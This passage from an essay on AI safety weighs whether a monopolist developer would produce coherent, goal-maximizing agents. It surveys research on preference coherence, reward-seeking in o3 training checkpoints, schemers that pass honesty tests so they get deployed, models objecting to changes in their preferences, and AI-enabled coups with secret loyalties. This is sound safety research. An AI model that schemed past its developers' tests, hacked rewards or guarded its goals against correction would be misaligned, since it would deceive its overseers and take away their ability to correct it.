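Suspending selection for coherence therefore reduces the gain in performance by only about 13%, while reversing it halves the gain. Even if a company with rivals only suspended the selection, it would fall a little further behind them with each generation, whereas a monopolist could bear the loss.

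A developer without rivals would still need a reason to avoid building single-minded agents. The best one is that it would bear more of the harm its agents cause. If an accident turned the public against AI agents, a company with a fifth of the market would bear a fifth of the lost sales, while a monopolist would bear all of them. But single-minded agents may be better at finishing long tasks, and a monopolist wants that too. Its managers might also prefer to avoid an argument about changing agents that seem to work well.

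Inspection can fail even when a developer is under no time pressure. The essay on behavioural selection describes "honest tests", in which a developer credibly offers a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants only reward will accept and expose itself. A schemer behaves well to gain influence for a hidden goal. It has reason to refuse the offer because it wants to be deployed, so the developer may keep it.

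### Coherence without competition

Training alone may favour broad motives over narrow ones. An agent with a separate motive for every familiar task has nothing to guide it in an unfamiliar one. A broad motive, such as getting a high score, works there immediately, so training strengthens it. The essay compares this to language models learning general patterns instead of memorising texts. It also allows that a patchwork of motives could be enough if developers used only a few reward functions. A monopolist that served fewer markets could keep that number small.

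Developers also train for consistency on purpose. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) describes methods that teach a model to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail, and others that stabilise its character. Safety is one motive. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that nobody can trust an agent whose choices in one situation don't help predict its choices in another, and suggests using the paper's coherence test as a reward signal. A cautious monopolist might therefore make its agents coherent sooner than a careless one.

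This can strengthen bad habits along with good ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency training increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, by about 20% in a small pretrained model. It had almost no effect on sycophancy in a version already trained on human feedback, and it reduced cheating for reward by about 15% in both models.

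An agent might also unify its own motives. Suppose a programming agent has one motive to finish quickly and another to keep its code tidy. The first makes it skip the planning, and the second makes it stop halfway and start again, so the work ends up late and untidy. If the agent can reflect on this, it may see that a fixed rule, such as tidying once at the end, would serve both motives better. It could adopt the rule, then find and settle the next conflict. After enough of these settlements, its choices might serve one consistent ranking, even if it never faced a rival. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the original model left out the effect of this kind of reflection on an AI's motives.

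Shard theorists accept much of this but deny that it leads to the maximizer people fear. In their view, an agent would write the ranking to serve its existing shards, and would reject any version whose consequences it foresaw and disliked. An agent that cared about tidy code wouldn't knowingly adopt a ranking that led it to cover the planet in tidy code. It would also have little reason to settle conflicts that arise only in situations it never expects to meet, so it might become coherent in its daily work and stay inconsistent elsewhere. Not all agents want a permanent goal, either, and plenty of people would refuse a pill that turned them into perfect maximizers.

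The reply is persuasive for an agent that understands what it is choosing. But shards may not be very clever, and they could settle on a ranking without foreseeing its consequences. The ranking might also suit the agent perfectly but be bad for everyone else. Rivalry could also push agents to unify their motives before they understood the consequences, and a monopoly would remove only this third danger. To block self-revision more generally, the company would have to stop its agents from rewriting their own instructions or training their successors.

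### Do larger models have one ranking?

The best-known evidence that coherence grows with scale comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which each model preferred. They then gave every outcome a utility with an average *μ* and a variance *σ*², and modelled the chance of choosing *x* over *y* as

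P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. The more accurately the formula predicts a model's choices, the more those choices resemble a single ranking with some noise.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models showed preference cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Random answers would produce them in 25%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, these models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. They were also more opposed than smaller models to futures in which their own preferences had changed.

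Ajayi and colleagues set a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from the same list, from the least to the most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. The table gives the share of comparisons that met this standard in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

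| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest of the three models was less coherent than the middle one, with or without time to reason. The standard is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. But reasoning improved all three models, and agents that work alone for hours do a lot of reasoning.

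Some of the inconsistency also has a pattern. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a model that would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but would strongly prefer to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete. Such cycles persisted when the experimenters kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. Several rankings predicted the choices better than one, much as shard theory would suggest. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that no single utility function could reproduce models' estimates of what a person would pay for different items. Those estimates concern somebody else's preferences, so they are weaker evidence about a model's own.

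### Do models act on their rankings?

A model could rank outcomes consistently and still ignore the ranking when doing a task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that one ranking per subject predicted about 94% of the choices made by seven models. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Other models judged the work without knowing what was at stake. Work done for a favoured outcome beat work done for a disfavoured one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so they were able to try harder.

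*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from the actions they chose when outcomes were uncertain. The inferred preferences described the models' behaviour much better than the preferences the models stated. Answers to questionnaires about things such as parrots and paintings are therefore a poor guide to whether a model acts coherently, which is what matters here.

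*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated each model's abilities from small subtasks, then checked whether the model used them in a larger task. Most models did not use them fully, especially when they had to gather information. This comparison is useful because a high score alone can reflect ability rather than motivation.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, repeated each task many times and divided a model's error into two parts:

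error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error due to variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that always makes the same mistake, to 1, for a model whose mistakes are entirely random. The longer models reasoned or acted, the more random their mistakes became. Larger models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisier.

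Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may cause accidents more often than it steadily pursues a bad goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's remaining error that comes from variance, so it cannot show whether this is true. If a model's error fell from 0.10 to 0.02 and its variance from 0.05 to 0.016, its error-incoherence would rise from 50% to 80%, even though its behaviour had become much more consistent. The models they tested were also from 2025, and developers have since trained agents for much longer tasks.

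### What more reinforcement learning does

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

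An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The trend also appeared in other coding tests, although its strength varied.

This is the clearest sign so far of one motive coming to guide a model's behavior across many tasks, and it arose within a single training run. A monopolist that trained its models the same way could expect the same result. But the resulting behavior falls short of that of a coherent maximizer. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek a grader's approval in programming and rely on quite different habits in conversation.

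Other kinds of training have much less effect. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked a small model's opinions on subjects such as abortion. After the model had learned from example conversations, training it on people's preferences between pairs of answers hardly changed those opinions. A developer without rivals could rely more on such methods if it could accept agents that were worse at long tasks.

### Would copies of one system compete?

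In the extreme case, millions of copies of one AI system do most of the world's work. Frank's model of competition within groups suggests that identical copies need no policing, but this depends on whether they want the same outcome. Copies that all want a particular bridge built can share the work. If each instead wants a high score on its own task, their goals differ, as when twins both want the front seat. Even perfect copies could therefore compete if reinforcement learning produces agents that each seek approval from their own grader.

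An agent made of shards might also disagree with its copies. The essay on behavioural selection describes an experimental model that cheated on programming tests but behaved well in conversation. If a company used one copy of such a model to write software and another to deal with the client, the two copies might disagree about whether to admit a fault.

Copies also change as they work. Jhaveri and colleagues cite evidence that models drift from their usual character during long conversations and tasks, and that the further they drift, the more readily they comply with harmful requests. Copies that share a memory could also influence one another, because a note that leads copies to repeat it will spread through the memory even if it is useless.

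For example, suppose 100 copies out of a million pick up such a note, and the ratio of copies with it to copies without it grows by 10% a week. After about 97 weeks, half of the copies would have it. The system could prevent this by restoring every copy from a master file each week, but the copies would then forget everything else they had learned. To keep the useful lessons, it would have to decide which ones were useful, which is itself a form of selection.

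### Could a dominant system keep its goals fixed?

Checking that each successor keeps the same goals takes time, which puts an agent with rivals at a disadvantage, but a dominant system could spend a century on the checks. Removing all competition might therefore help coherent maximizers in this one respect. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models object more to changes in their preferences, which gives some reason to think a system might try to guard its goals, although none of their models resisted such a change in practice.

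Even with fixed goals, a dominant AI system would have to go on trying new methods and keeping the ones that worked. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to whatever a powerful system does. In their imagined example, rival booking systems reserve restaurant tables they may not need. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in past behaviour, the sooner the pattern disappears. Trivedi and colleagues also note that an AI system can change its methods within days, while organisations take months and laws take longer, so people might adapt too slowly to restrain it.

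### How a leader stays ahead

An AI developer's monopoly lasts only while nobody else can copy its model. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download and cannot take them back. A thief who stole a secret model would get the results of years of work in one file, but would still need a lot of chips to run it.

Followers can also catch up by legitimate means. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. On that trend, a follower with a twenty-seventh of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in three years, provided the better methods spread. The leader could stay ahead by improving as fast as before, but it would then have to keep selecting strongly for performance. It could instead stop others from catching up,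 but a company with enough control over chips, research and foreign governments to do that would be close to a singleton.

Merging the western developers would have mixed effects on these threats. Hadshar and Davidson think that one project would probably be easier to protect from theft because it would have fewer places to attack. But it might employ as many people as the separate companies did, and a government might be able to guard several projects to the same standard. A larger American lead could discourage China from racing, or it could prompt China to speed up, in which case the merger would strengthen competition among states.

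### Proposals for a single project

An international project would try to bring those states in. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. It includes a draft treaty in plain English because most proposals on this scale are too vague to assess.

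A narrower design would give one project the sole right to increase the computation used in pretraining and ban it from all other business. Private companies would turn its models into products and compete to sell them. This would stop the race to pretrain larger models and prevent the project from charging monopoly prices for the products. But companies would still compete over how to train and use agents. Starting from the same model would give them more reason to look for an advantage in reinforcement learning, where a single motive gained strength in the o3 experiments.

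According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, if AI started to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having planned it. *AI centralization and the One Ring* makes a deliberately one-sided case for worrying about a single project that gets so far ahead, though it grants that many separate developers might find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether one western project would be better than several, but tentatively guess that it would be worse because it would concentrate power.

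Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but AI agents that replaced them might obey. The head of the only leading developer could have exclusive access to the most capable agents, or could have them trained with a secret loyalty that outsiders failed to detect.

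Selection would then favour loyalty, among other traits. Someone planning a coup would discard an agent that usually obeys but also cares about the law, and keep a version without scruples. In that case, the end of competition would redirect selection towards agents whose overriding aim is to obey a particular person.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best models available to many parties. These measures would make it harder for a small group to take over, but they would also allow more companies and states to build competing agents. A single project could instead give courts, legislatures and several governments the right to inspect and use its models. These bodies would need to secure that right early, because they might be unable to enforce it once the project controlled the most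 capable agents.
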